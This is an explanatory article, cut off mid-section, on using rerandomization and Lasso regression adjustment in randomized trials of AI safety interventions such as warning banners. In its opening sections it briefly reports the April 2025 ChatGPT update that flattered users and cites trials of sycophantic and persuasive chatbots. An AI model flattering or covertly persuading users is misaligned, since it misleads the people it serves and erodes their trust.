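# Rerandomization and Lasso adjustment in randomized trials of AI safety interventions

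## Trials of AI safety interventions and the two uses of covariates

In a randomized trial of an AI safety intervention, a developer makes a protective change for a random half of a set of users or prompts and compares their outcomes with those of the other half. The change may be an on-screen warning, a new way of responding to people in crisis, or a new model with further safety training. Before the trial, the developer often knows things about each user, such as the age of their account, their weekly hours of use and their usual topics. Statisticians call these covariates, which are any characteristics of a unit (here a user or a prompt) that are fixed before assignment.

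Researchers can use covariates before a trial, to form two similar groups through rerandomization, and after it, to correct the result for the remaining chance differences through regression adjustment. When there are hundreds of covariates, the adjustment has to select the few that matter. A standard choice for this is the Lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero.

Several recent trials have tested warnings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label and three groups saw banners of increasing severity. The banners that warned of flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. In *Toward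 Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults talked with a persuasive chatbot. A label identifying it as AI made no practical difference, but disclosing its persuasive purpose and instructions cut the average shift in attitude from about 13 points on a 100-point scale to 6.3. Researchers can also randomize the model's behaviour. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials that varied how strongly a model sought a bond with its users.

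Developers have their own interventions that would suit such a trial. Anthropic runs a small model on Claude.ai that flags conversations about suicide or self-harm and shows a banner with helplines. OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model on sets of test prompts about emotional reliance and mental health. A developer could give the banner, or the newer version, to a random half of its users and follow both halves.

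However, random assignment does not help if the developer measures the wrong thing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company tests new models on a small number of users before launch and looks at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. In April 2025, an update that flattered users did well on such a test. OpenAI launched it, began to withdraw it three days later, and afterwards conceded that the test had lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

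### What a trial estimates

Take a score of how heavily a user relies on the chatbot at the end of a trial. In the framework that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later made popular, each user *i* has two potential outcomes: Yᵢ(1), the score that the user would have with the intervention, and Yᵢ(0), the score without it. The difference between them is the effect on that user. Nobody can observe it, since each user ends up in only one group. The trial aims instead at the average treatment effect,

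τ = (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)],

which is the mean outcome if all *n* units had the intervention, minus the mean if none had it.

The notation assumes that each user has one outcome with the intervention and one without, whatever happens to everybody else. For this to hold, one unit's assignment must not affect another's outcome, and there must be only one version of the treatment, as Bloniarz, Liu and colleagues (2015) explain in *Lasso adjustments of treatment effect estimates in randomized experiments*. A chatbot trial could easily violate both conditions. Users may share transcripts or an account with someone in the other group, and the developer may update the model halfway through. Rerandomization does not protect against these problems, and Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025), in their review *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?*, know of no work on rerandomized experiments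 in which units affect one another.

The natural estimate of τ is the treated group's mean outcome minus the control group's, called the difference in means. To judge how far this estimate may be from τ, Neyman treated the units, their covariates and both their potential outcomes as fixed, and the assignment as the only source of chance. This approach, called design-based inference, describes how much the estimate would vary if the developer could redraw the assignment repeatedly for the same users. It does not require the outcome to follow a linear model, or any other model. However, the conclusion applies to the users in the trial, and extending it to the many millions outside requires a further argument.

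Under complete randomization, where every split of the units into two groups of the set sizes is equally likely, the variance of the difference in means is

S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − S_τ²/n.

Here n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the treated and control groups, S₁² and S₀² are the variances of the two potential outcomes across all the units, and S_τ² is the variance of the individual effects. The first two terms can be estimated from the data, but S_τ² cannot, because only one of each unit's potential outcomes is observed. Neyman left that term out. Since a variance cannot be negative, the resulting estimate is on average either correct or too large. The confidence interval is therefore conservative, meaning that it covers the true effect at least as often as it should and may be wider than necessary. *Design-based theory for Lasso adjustment in randomized block experiments* (Zhu, Liu and Yang, 2021) gives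 the formula for experiments that randomize within several blocks of similar units, which reduces to the one above when there is a single block.

### A trial with 4,000 users

Suppose a developer enrols 4,000 users in a trial with two arms (groups) of 2,000 and has 300 covariates for each user. The developer records two outcomes, the reliance score and a harm that affects 2 in 1,000 users. The reliance score has a standard deviation of 1, and a linear function of the covariates accounts for 40% of its variance (R² = 0.4).

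The rate of harm is invented but has a realistic order of magnitude. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's estimates that, in a single week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal intent and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. These figures count signs of distress, not harm caused by the chatbot. But small rates matter at this scale. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, and 2 in 1,000 of them would be 1.8 million people.

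For the reliance score, Neyman's formula gives a variance of 1/2,000 + 1/2,000 = 0.001, or a standard error of 0.032. A single covariate shows where much of that uncertainty comes from. Suppose 1,200 of the 4,000 users are heavy users, whose scores average one standard deviation above everyone else's. An even split would put 600 of them in each arm. A random split is typically off by about 15, and in roughly one draw out of 25 it is off by 30 or more, with for instance 630 heavy users in the treated arm and 570 in the control arm. Heavy users then make up 31.5% of the treated arm and 28.5% of the control arm. This gap of 0.03 by itself moves the difference in means by 0.03, so an intervention with no effect would appear to raise reliance by about one standard error.

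Bloniarz and colleagues describe one such accident in PAC-man, a British trial of a heart catheter in 65 intensive care units. The patients' estimated risk of death before treatment was higher in the control group (p = 0.005), so the plain difference in means may have made the catheter look better than it was. Some imbalance of this kind becomes almost certain as the number of covariates grows. Morgan and Rubin (2012) calculate that with ten independent covariates there is a 40% chance that at least one will differ "significantly" between the groups at the 5% level. With 300, the developer should expect about 15 to do so. A bigger trial does not solve the problem, because the confidence interval shrinks at the same rate as the imbalances, and an equally rare imbalance still shifts the estimate by the same fraction of the interval's width.

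Both remedies go back to Ronald Fisher. In 1926 he warned that most experimenters would be "shocked" to see how unevenly a random assignment distributes their plots of land, and he recommended blocking, or randomizing separately within groups of similar plots. Blocking becomes awkward with many covariates, or with continuous ones. Morgan and Rubin report, at third hand, that Fisher said he would draw again if the experiment had not yet started. Experimenters did so informally for decades, until Morgan and Rubin set out the conditions under which the practice is valid. For the analysis, Fisher argued in 1932 that regression on covariates improves precision, assuming the regression model is correct. David Freedman dropped that assumption in 2008 and used Neyman's framework to show that adjustment can make the estimate less precise even in large samples, that the usual standard error can be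 wrong, and that small samples bring some bias. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, answered that in large samples these problems are minor or easy to fix. If the analyst fits a separate regression in each arm, adjustment cannot reduce large-sample precision, even when the linear model is false.

### Rerandomization

The procedure that Morgan and Rubin lay down has six steps:

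1. Collect the covariates of all the units.
2. Fix a balance rule, which divides all possible assignments into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
3. Assign the units to the two arms at random.
4. Check the assignment against the rule. If it fails, go back to step 3 and draw again.
5. Run the trial with the first assignment that passes.
6. Analyse the outcomes with a randomization test, which compares the observed estimate with those that other acceptable assignments would have produced had the intervention affected nobody.

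The usual rule sets a ceiling on the Mahalanobis distance, a single number for the imbalance of several covariates at once. Write x̄₁ and x̄₀ for the lists of covariate means in the treated and control arms. The distance is

M = (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ [cov(x̄₁ − x̄₀)]⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₀),

where the matrix in the middle holds the variances and correlations that these differences have under complete randomization. With one covariate, M is just the squared difference in units of its standard error. The split of 630 heavy users against 570 has a difference of 0.03 and a standard error of 0.0145, so M is about 4.3. With several covariates, the matrix prevents double counting. Hours of use and number of messages tend to rise and fall together, and an arm with too many of both has in effect one imbalance and not two.

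In a large trial, M follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each covariate in the rule. The developer can use this distribution to find the ceiling for any desired acceptance probability, which is the share of random assignments that pass. Ribeiro Junior and Branson report that 0.01 and 0.001 are common choices. If the developer balances ten of the 300 covariates, M averages 10 over all assignments, and an acceptance probability of 0.01 corresponds to a ceiling of about 2.6. The computer then needs 100 draws on average to find an assignment that passes.

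According to Morgan and Rubin, the most common criticism of rerandomization is that textbook standard errors and tests no longer apply. This is correct, but the textbook formula errs on the safe side by overstating the uncertainty, and the randomization test in step 6 takes the rerandomization rule into account. The other criticisms they know of concern experimenters who redraw without fixing a rule in advance, which step 2 prevents. A more practical restriction is that the developer must have all the covariates before assigning anyone. Rerandomization therefore suits a trial on existing accounts but not one that assigns new users as they sign up, for which Morgan and Rubin refer readers to other methods.

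### Regression adjustment and the Lasso

Lin explains adjustment with an old problem from survey sampling. A researcher wants to know the average area of the leaves on a plant. Measuring area is slow and weighing is quick, so the researcher weighs every leaf but measures the area of only a sample. If the sampled leaves are lighter than average, they are probably smaller than average too, and the researcher should revise the estimate upwards. Similarly, the treated arm of a trial is a random sample of the 4,000 users. The developer sees outcomes with the intervention only for that sample, but knows everyone's covariates.

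With two arms of equal size, the adjusted estimate is

τ̂_adj = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀβ̂,

or in words, the difference in means minus the coefficients times the imbalance. The coefficients β̂ are the average of those from two regressions of the outcome on the covariates, one in each arm. (When the arms differ in size, the coefficients from the smaller arm get more weight.) For the heavy users the coefficient is about 1 and the imbalance 0.03, so the formula subtracts 0.03 and the spurious effect disappears.

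With hundreds of covariates, ordinary least squares begins to fit noise. Each of the 300 coefficients has some error, which the formula multiplies by the covariate's imbalance and adds to the estimate. Even if no covariate were related to the score, a regression on 300 of them in an arm of 2,000 users would appear to explain about 15% of the score's variance. The residual variation would then look too small, and a standard error computed from it without correction would be too small as well.

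Morgan and Rubin quote a formula from D. R. Cox for the loss of precision. Regression removes a share (1 + M/n)R² − M/n of the variance, where M is the Mahalanobis distance for all the covariates in the regression. Under complete randomization M averages 300 here, so with 4,000 users the reduction drops from 40% to about 35%, which is tolerable. With 400 users and the same 300 covariates, the formula gives a negative number, so adjustment increases the variance, and separate regressions in arms of 200 have no unique solution. A developer can run into the same problems with 4,000 users by adding products of covariates, such as hours of use times age of account, because 300 covariates form 44,850 pairs.

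The Lasso guards against this with a penalty. In the treated arm, for example, it chooses the coefficients β that minimize

(1/2n₁) Σ [Yᵢ − Ȳ₁ − (xᵢ − x̄₁)ᵀβ]² + λ Σ |βⱼ|.

The left-hand sum runs over the users in the arm and measures how badly the regression fits. The right-hand sum runs over the covariates and adds a penalty of λ for every unit of coefficient. Because this penalty uses the absolute value, the penalty per unit stays the same all the way down to zero. The Lasso therefore selects covariates by giving a coefficient of exactly zero to any covariate that would improve the fit by less than λ per unit of coefficient. In the simplest case, the covariates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The Lasso then moves every ordinary coefficient towards zero by λ, and sets those smaller than λ in absolute value to zero.

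In the example, with 2,000 in an arm, a covariate unrelated to the score will still have an estimated coefficient of around 0.02 in either direction by chance, and the largest of 300 such coefficients will be somewhat under 0.07. A λ of 0.07 removes nearly all of them but only shrinks a real coefficient of 0.30 to 0.23. The method therefore depends on sparsity, the assumption that a few covariates account for most of the predictive power. If the 40% came from 300 tiny contributions, the penalty would remove those contributions along with the noise.

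In practice the analyst chooses λ by cross-validation, fitting on part of the data and checking the predictions on the rest. Because the Lasso shrinks the coefficients it keeps, part of the imbalance remains uncorrected. Bloniarz and colleagues got particularly good results from a variant that uses the Lasso to select the covariates and then estimates their coefficients by ordinary regression.

Zhu and colleagues combine rerandomization with Lasso adjustment. The experimenter balances a small, fixed set of covariates that seem most relevant at the time of assignment, then uses the Lasso to adjust for the rest. This is partly because there are no outcomes yet at assignment, so it is hard to know which of several hundred covariates to balance. An AI developer may be better off than most experimenters, since its logs may already contain last month's reliance scores for the same users. Balancing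 some covariates in advance also makes the result easier to trust, because the experimenter sets the balance rule before seeing any outcomes and so can't tune it to get a desired result. An analyst who tries many regressions, however, can report the most pleasing one. Lin, who defends adjustment, considers this danger and the transparency of the plain difference in means the strongest reasons for preferring the unadjusted estimate.

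### The gain on the reliance score

If the adjustment captures everything that a linear function of the covariates can predict, it reduces the variance of the estimate by 40%, from 0.001 to 0.0006, which lowers the standard error from 0.032 to 0.024. Without covariates, the developer would need 4,000/0.6, or about 6,700, users to get the same precision.

Adjustment also lets the trial detect smaller effects. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per condition to detect differences of 0.15 standard deviations, and they compared the groups without adjusting for covariates. At the usual 80% power, a trial with 2,000 users per arm can detect a difference of about 0.09 without adjustment and about 0.07 with it. This gain is a best case, because a real Lasso fit will miss some of the 40% of variance that the covariates could explain.

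Morgan and Rubin show that neither rerandomization nor regression adjustment can remove more than the share R² of the variance, and the two gains are not additive. According to Ribeiro Junior and Branson, rerandomization does not make an estimate more precise in large samples if the estimate already adjusts for all the covariates in the balance rule, although it has some benefit in their simulations of smaller samples. The benefit to the developer of doing both is therefore less clear than the benefit of doing either.

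The harm outcome is a much harder test. At a rate of 2 in 1,000, the developer can expect about four cases in each arm, and covariates that predict reliance well may do little to predict which users come to harm. Statisticians developed these methods on field plots, hospital patients and college students, mostly with outcomes that vary from one unit to the next. It is not yet known whether the gain carries over to trials of AI safeguards or, separately, whether any of it remains when the outcome is a rare harm.

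## What balancing covariates at assignment achieves

Suppose the developer in the example balances five of the 300 covariates, including whether someone is a heavy user, and accepts one random assignment in a thousand. The Mahalanobis distance can then be at most 0.21. No covariate in the rule can differ between the arms by more than √0.21, or 0.46, standard errors, so the 1,200 heavy users can split no more unevenly than 606 to 594. Complete randomization would typically split them about 615 to 585. How much this balancing helps depends on how well the five covariates predict the outcome and how many covariates the rule includes.

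### The distribution of the estimate

Morgan and Rubin calculated the gain in precision for arms of equal size, normally distributed covariates and outcomes, and an intervention with the same effect on everyone. Li, Ding and Rubin (2016), in *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments*, removed these assumptions for large trials. They split the error of the difference in means τ̂ into a part that the balancing covariates can predict and a part that they cannot:

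(τ̂ − τ)/SE ≈ √(1 − R²) · ε + √R² · L.

SE is the standard error under complete randomization, and R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the balancing covariates explain. The unpredictable part, ε, is a standard normal variable that rerandomization does not change. The predictable part, L, is a truncated normal variable. One can simulate it by drawing a standard normal value for each of the *d* balancing covariates, discarding the whole set if the sum of their squares exceeds the ceiling *a*, and otherwise keeping one of the values. With five covariates and a ceiling of 0.21, L always lies between −0.46 and 0.46, whereas a standard normal variable falls outside that range about two times in three.

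The variance of L is

v = P(χ²(d+2) ≤ a) / P(χ²(d) ≤ a),

where χ²(d) is a chi-square variable with *d* degrees of freedom. Rerandomization therefore multiplies the variance of the difference in means by

1 − (1 − v)R².

The number v is also the average Mahalanobis distance among accepted assignments divided by the average among all assignments. It would be 0 if every accepted assignment were perfectly balanced, and 1 if the rule did not improve balance on average.

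For five covariates and an acceptance probability of 0.001, v is about 0.03. Suppose those five explain 30% of the variance of the reliance score, while all 300 together can explain 40%. The variance of the estimate then falls to 1 − 0.97 × 0.3, or 71%, of its original value. The standard error drops from 0.032 to 0.027, and the developer would need about 5,600 users to match that without covariates. As v approaches zero, the variance ratio approaches 1 − R², which Lin's regression achieves after the trial with the same covariates.

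Neyman's textbook interval is too wide after rerandomization. Li and colleagues instead estimate R² from the trial's data, simulate the distribution above, and use it to construct an interval that is still conservative but shorter than Neyman's. This interval can also be used to answer a broader question than the randomization test, which requires a hypothesis about the effect on every user.

These are large-sample results, and they require that no single unit dominate the outcome or the covariates. In simulations with a yes-or-no outcome and between 1,000 and 5,000 units, Li and colleagues found that the approximation was close even with a tenth of the units in the treated arm, but the outcome occurred in roughly half the units. In the developer's trial, about eight users account for all the harm, so each contributes about an eighth of the outcome's variance, and the approximation may be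 poor.

### Why balancing everything balances little

A developer with 300 covariates may be tempted to put them all into the rule. The formula for v shows what would happen at an acceptance probability of 0.001:

| Covariates in the rule | Ceiling a | v | Share of the possible gain achieved (1 − v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 88% |
| 20 | 5.9 | 0.26 | 74% |
| 50 | 25 | 0.46 | 54% |
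| 300 | 230 | 0.75 | 25% |

With five covariates, the Mahalanobis distance averages 5 and has a standard deviation of about 3, so it is often close to zero by luck. With 300 covariates, it averages 300 and has a standard deviation of only about 24. A draw that balances some covariates well will balance others badly, and the total hardly changes from one draw to the next, so the best assignment in a thousand is only slightly better balanced than a typical one.

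In the example, balancing all 300 covariates gives an R² of 0.4 but a v of 0.75, so the variance falls by only 10%. Five covariates with an R² just over 0.1 would do just as well. Drawing more assignments would not solve the problem, because the chi-square formula implies that reaching a v of 0.03 with 300 covariates would require an acceptance probability of around 1 in 10¹⁶⁶.

The formula for v does not include the number of users, so a trial with a million users balances 300 covariates no better than a trial with 4,000 unless the developer also makes the rule stricter. In *Rerandomization with Diminishing Covariate Imbalance and Diverging Number of Covariates*, Wang and Li (2021) let both the number of covariates and the strictness of the rule change as the trial grows. They proved that v goes to zero only if the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the acceptance probability, grows faster than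 the number of covariates. If it grows more slowly, v goes to 1 and the benefit disappears. But p cannot shrink too quickly either, because it must stay large compared with the error in the normal approximation behind the theory.

Their theorem requires the number of covariates to grow more slowly than n^(2/7) for the approximation to hold. Since n^(2/7) is about 11 for 4,000 users and about 52 for a million, the number of covariates can grow only about fivefold when the trial grows 250-fold. These figures are not cutoffs, because the condition applies to a sequence of ever larger trials and would be the same if both figures were multiplied by ten. A developer therefore cannot use it to decide whether 15 covariates are too many for 4,000 users.

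Meeting this condition does not guarantee a gain in precision either. For the gain to last as the trial grows, Wang and Li recommend that the number of covariates rise no faster than the logarithm of n, which is about 8 for 4,000 users and 14 for a million. This is again a rate rather than a limit for a given trial, but together with the table it supports using a short list of covariates even in a very large trial.

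### Choosing and weighting the covariates

Adding a covariate to the rule raises R² or leaves it unchanged, but it also raises v. Ribeiro Junior and Branson describe the choice of covariates as a trade-off between the two. In the example, going from five covariates to ten raises v from 0.03 to 0.12, so the five new covariates are worth including only if they raise R² from 30% to more than about 33%.

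R² is unknown before the trial, but earlier outcomes can help estimate it. According to Zhu and colleagues, Johansson and Schultzberg (2020) ran the Lasso on pre-experiment outcomes and covariates, then rerandomized on the covariates it selected. A chatbot developer could do the same with last month's reliance scores, and last month's score would probably be the best predictor. The 4,000 users would supply only about eight earlier cases of the harm, too few to fit the model. The developer could instead fit the model on users outside the trial, if it had recorded the harm for them in the same way.

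An experimenter with a rough idea of which covariates matter most can also sort them into tiers, as Morgan and Rubin proposed in 2015. The most important covariates get their own strict limit on imbalance. Each later tier gets a looser limit, which applies only to the part of its covariates that earlier tiers don't predict.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with data from a trial of support services and cash awards for first-year students at a Canadian university. They put the high-school grade average alone in the top tier, four covariates such as age and gender in the middle, and ten others, including the parents' education, at the bottom. Each tier had an acceptance probability of 0.1, for 0.001 overall. By the formula for v, the tiered rule removes over 99% of the variance of the imbalance in high-school grades, about 83% in the middle tier and 62% in the bottom tier. A single rule for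 all 15 covariates would remove 80% for each covariate.

They then simulated outcomes from a model fitted to the students' real grades. When the covariates explained 23% of the variance, as they did in the real data, the tiered rule improved precision as much as adding 24% more students would. When they explained 50%, it was equivalent to adding 80% more. The method depends on a good guess about which covariates matter most, since a developer who puts a useless covariate in the top tier uses most of the rule's strictness to balance it.

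Two other variants deal with overlapping covariates, such as hours of use, number of messages and number of active days. Wang and Li mention ridge rerandomization (Branson and Shao, 2021) and a version based on principal components (Zhang, Yin and Rubin, 2021). The Mahalanobis distance gives equal weight to every independent direction in which the covariates vary, including directions in which users hardly differ. Ridge rerandomization reduces the weight of the latter by adding a constant to the variances before inverting the covariance matrix. Principal components are weighted sums of the covariates, ordered by how much users differ on them, and the experimenter balances only the first few. Both methods can make a long list of covariates manageable, but neither uses the outcome. The ways in which users differ most may have little to do with how much they come to rely on a chatbot, and in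 that case balancing them would not make the estimate more precise.

### Keeping the best of many draws

Many experimenters draw a fixed number of assignments, say 1,000, and keep the most balanced one instead of setting a ceiling. Some companies' tools for online experiments also have this method built in. Wang and Li (2023) note that field experimenters in development economics have long used both ceilings and best-of-many draws, and they supply the missing theory for the latter in *Asymptotic Theory of the Best-Choice Rerandomization using the Mahalanobis Distance*.

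The estimate again has a normal part and a constrained part, but v is now the average distance of the best draw divided by the number of covariates. Keeping the best of 1,000 draws works much like accepting draws with probability 1 in 1,000. With five covariates, v is about 0.04, compared with 0.03 under that acceptance rule. The computation always finishes after a known number of draws, but the imbalance has no upper limit, so the best draw can occasionally have mediocre balance.

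Since more draws give better balance, it is natural to ask why the experimenter should stop at 1,000. If some covariates are continuous, a computer that searched every possible assignment would usually find a single best one, along with its mirror image if the arms are equal in size. The design would then involve almost no chance. With only two acceptable assignments, the p-value of a randomization test cannot be lower than 0.5. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the intervention had no effect.)

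This danger is remote for 4,000 users, who can be split into two equal arms in about 10¹²⁰² ways, but it is real when there are few units. Suppose a developer assigns the intervention to 10 of 20 client companies. There are 184,756 ways to do so, and an acceptance probability of 0.001 leaves about 185 of them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.01. At an acceptance probability of 0.0001, only about 18 assignments remain and the smallest p-value is about 0.11, so no result could be significant at the 5% level.

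A very strict rule can also do harm because, as Kapelner, Krieger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Rerandomization Designs via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments*, the few assignments with the best balance on measured covariates may all be badly unbalanced on an unmeasured one. Such imbalances tend to average out when many assignments are acceptable, but may not when only a handful are. Their method sets the ceiling on imbalance according to how much protection the experimenter wants against a large error. They developed it for continuous outcomes and left yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a harm occurred, to later work.

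Banerjee and colleagues (2020), whose analysis Wang and Li discuss, advise using fewer draws than there are units, which would allow up to 4,000 in the example. In Wang and Li's theory, the bound on the approximation's error is proportional to the number of draws. Their simulations show that the worst-case error of the estimate tends to rise with the number of draws and the number of covariates, and that trimming extreme covariate values reduces this error considerably. Trimming would suit usage logs, where a few people may spend many times longer with a chatbot than everyone else.

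Making a strict acceptance criterion even stricter adds little precision. With five covariates that explain 30% of the variance in the outcome, lowering the acceptance probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces v from 0.03 to about 0.01, which cuts the variance of the estimate by less than 1%.

### Choosing covariates after seeing the outcomes

If the developer plans to adjust for the balancing covariates anyway, rerandomization needs a justification other than large-sample precision. Lu and Ding (2025) offer one in *Rerandomization for covariate balance mitigates p-hacking caused by strategically selecting covariates*. P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A developer that tests its own safeguard has a commercial interest in a favourable result, and even an honest analyst may try several sets of covariates and find reasons to prefer the one that gives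 the best result.

Lu and Ding assume the worst case. With K balancing covariates, there are 2ᴷ possible sets to adjust for, including none of them and all of them. The analyst runs Lin's regression with every set and reports the smallest p-value. Suppose that the true average effect is zero and the analyst calls any p-value of α or less significant, where α is usually 0.05. In large samples:

- For any ceiling on the Mahalanobis distance, the probability of a false positive is no higher than it would be under complete randomization.
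- As the ceiling goes to zero, this probability falls to α or below.

Changing the set of covariates changes only the correction for imbalance that the regression subtracts from the difference in means. If the imbalance is close to zero, every set gives nearly the same estimate. The standard errors still differ, but in large samples the regression with all the covariates has the smallest one, so an analyst who searches for the smallest standard error will choose a legitimate analysis.

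The same reasoning shows how strict the rule must be. When the analyst drops a covariate, the estimate can move in the desired direction, by an amount that the ceiling limits. But the standard error also rises, because the regression explains less. If the ceiling is low enough, the rise in the standard error always cancels the benefit of the move. For a test at the 5% level, this happens when

a ≤ 1.96² Δ / (√(1 − R²) + √(1 − R² + Δ))²,

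where Δ is the smallest drop in R² that results from removing any one covariate.

If the covariates are uncorrelated and equally important, Δ is R²/K. Five such covariates with an R² of 0.6 need an acceptance probability of about 0.15%, slightly looser than the common choice of 0.1%. With an R² of 0.1, they need about 3 in a million. The reliance score has an R² of 0.3, so it needs about 1 in 11,000. A computer can easily draw 11,000 assignments, but an acceptance probability of 3 in a million would take over 300,000 draws on average, far more than Banerjee and colleagues advise for 4,000 users. Overlapping covariates lower the required probability further. If the number of messages adds almost no predictive power beyond hours of use, Δ is close to zero and so is the required ceiling.

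These thresholds are stricter than most developers need, because they eliminate the extra false positives completely. Lu and Ding also give an upper limit on the false positive rate that holds for any R² and any correlations. With five covariates, the worst possible search raises the rate from 5% to about 6.3% at an acceptance probability of 0.01, and to about 5.5% at 0.001. The analyst, or a reader who suspects a search, can correct for this increase by using a stricter p-value cutoff. In the 0.01 case, the cutoff would be 0.04 instead of 0.05, whereas the standard Bonferroni correction for 32 regressions would lower it to 0.0016.

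The limit weakens quickly as the number of covariates grows, which is another reason to keep the list short. With ten covariates and an acceptance probability of 0.001, the limit is already about 11%, and with 300 covariates it gives no protection.

A low R² also leaves an analyst less to exploit, because adjusting for one set of covariates or another barely changes the estimate. In Lu and Ding's simulations, false positives under complete randomization were most frequent when R² was high, which is also when rerandomization was most effective at reducing them. For a rare harm with an R² of 0.01, the formula would require an acceptance probability of about 9 in a billion, but choosing among such weak predictors could do little to distort the estimate even without rerandomization.

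Lu and Ding tried the method on the records of 368 students from another Canadian trial, using five covariates and setting the treatment effect to zero. Rerandomization generally reduced the false positive rate, more so with stricter rules, but did not always bring it down to 5%. Nobody has yet run this kind of check on data from a trial of an AI safeguard. The theorem does not depend on the subject matter, but it requires a large sample.

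However, it covers only choices among covariates in the balance rule. A developer that balances five covariates can still search the other 295 for adjustments that give a favorable result. Lu and Ding also exclude choices such as dropping some of the data, reporting a subgroup or switching to a nonlinear model. Balanced arms would not prevent a developer from choosing a more flattering outcome, either.

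The theorem covers an analyst who wants a significant result, such as evidence that a warning banner works, but not a developer who tests whether a new model causes harm and may hope for an insignificant result. Rerandomization still keeps the estimates close together, so the developer cannot easily make a harmful effect look smaller. But the developer could leave out the covariates and report the plain difference in means with its textbook standard error, which gives a wider interval and makes a real harm easier to dismiss as chance.

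A developer can prevent p-hacking without rerandomization by publishing its outcome, covariates and regression before the trial and keeping to them. Lu and Ding agree that researchers should pre-specify their analysis whenever possible, and warn against relying on a hacked p-value even after rerandomization. They add that detailed plans can be burdensome and that not every study requires one.

The reply is largely right. A plan can cover the outcome, the subgroups and the treatment of missing data, which a balance rule does not, and it works equally well when R² is low. It can also prevent a developer from choosing the widest interval. With 300 covariates, the plan doesn't have to name the ones to adjust for, because it can specify a Lasso to select them and the rule for setting its penalty.

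An analysis plan protects against p-hacking only if it is specific and someone can check that the developer followed it. A plan to "adjust for relevant usage covariates" would permit many regressions, but the choice among them would make little difference if the developer had balanced those covariates through rerandomization. Rerandomization requires only some computing time before the trial, though the developer must also document which covariates it balanced and how strictly, because outsiders need to know this. If the developer has already published a precise plan, rerandomization adds little protection against p-hacking.

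## What Lasso adjustment adds, alone and after rerandomization

Rerandomizing on five covariates leaves the balance of the other 295 to chance. In the running example, it reduces the variance of the estimated effect on the reliance score to 71% of its original value, while using all 300 covariates could reduce it to 60%. The analyst can try to achieve the remaining reduction after the trial, when the outcomes are available and the Lasso can select the covariates that predict them.

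### The estimator and its conditions

Bloniarz and colleagues run a separate Lasso in each arm and use its coefficients to correct that arm's mean outcome:

τ̂_Lasso = [Ȳ₁ − (x̄₁ − x̄)ᵀβ̂₁] − [Ȳ₀ − (x̄₀ − x̄)ᵀβ̂₀].

Here x̄ is the list of covariate means over all 4,000 users, and β̂₁ and β̂₀ are the Lasso coefficients from the treated and control arms. Each bracket estimates what the mean outcome would have been if all 4,000 users had been in that arm. In the unlucky split of heavy users, half of the 0.03 correction comes from lowering the treated mean and half from raising the control mean.

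If the coefficients came from independent data, such as the scores of users outside the trial, the estimate would be exactly unbiased. Taking them from the trial introduces a small bias, because the same random assignment produces both the imbalances and the errors in the coefficients. Bloniarz and colleagues therefore had to show that these errors become negligible in a large trial.

They start by splitting each potential outcome into a part that is linear in the covariates and a residual:

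Yᵢ(1) = Ȳ(1) + (xᵢ − x̄)ᵀβ₁ + eᵢ(1),

and likewise for Yᵢ(0). This does not assume that the relationship is linear, because the residual is by definition whatever the linear part misses. The theorem then needs these conditions, where *p* is the number of covariates and *s* is the number with nonzero coefficients, taken from whichever arm has more:

- **Stable arms.** The treated share n₁/n settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1 as the trial grows.
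- **Bounded fourth moments.** For every covariate, (1/n) Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)⁴ stays below a constant L, and so does the same average for the residuals.
- **Stable residual variance.** The averages of eᵢ(1)², eᵢ(0)² and eᵢ(1)eᵢ(0) settle at finite values.
- **Sparsity.** The ratio (s log p)/√n goes to zero. So does s√(log p) times δ, the largest covariance between a residual and any covariate.
- **Distinguishable covariates.** The relevant covariates are not so strongly correlated, with each other or with the rest, that the data cannot separate their effects.
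- **Penalty size.** The penalty λ is proportional to √(log p / n) + δ, with a constant in a certain range.

Extreme values in usage logs can make the condition on fourth moments less plausible. A normally distributed covariate with a standard deviation of 1 has a fourth moment of 3. A yes-or-no covariate that is true of only 8 users in 4,000, such as a rare conversation topic, has a fourth moment of about 500 when scaled to the same standard deviation. In simulations with very heavy-tailed covariates, Bloniarz and colleagues found that the Lasso-adjusted estimate was no longer normally distributed, although it still varied less than the difference in means. They suggest transforming such covariates, for example by taking logarithms.

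The penalty that the theorem requires can be too large for practical use. With 4,000 users in two equal arms and 300 roughly normal covariates, the theorem's constants require a λ above 0.37. If ten uncorrelated covariates contributed equally to an R² of 0.4, each would have a coefficient of 0.2, so this penalty would remove all ten. Bloniarz and colleagues report that cross-validation works well in simulations, but their theorem does not establish that it chooses a suitable penalty.

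### How many covariates can matter

The sparsity condition limits how much errors in the Lasso coefficients can shift the estimated effect. With arms of equal size, let β̂ be the average of the two arms' coefficients and β the average of the values they estimate. The errors shift the estimate by (x̄₁ − x̄₀)ᵀ(β̂ − β), up to sign. This shift is at most the largest absolute covariate imbalance times the sum of the absolute errors in β̂.

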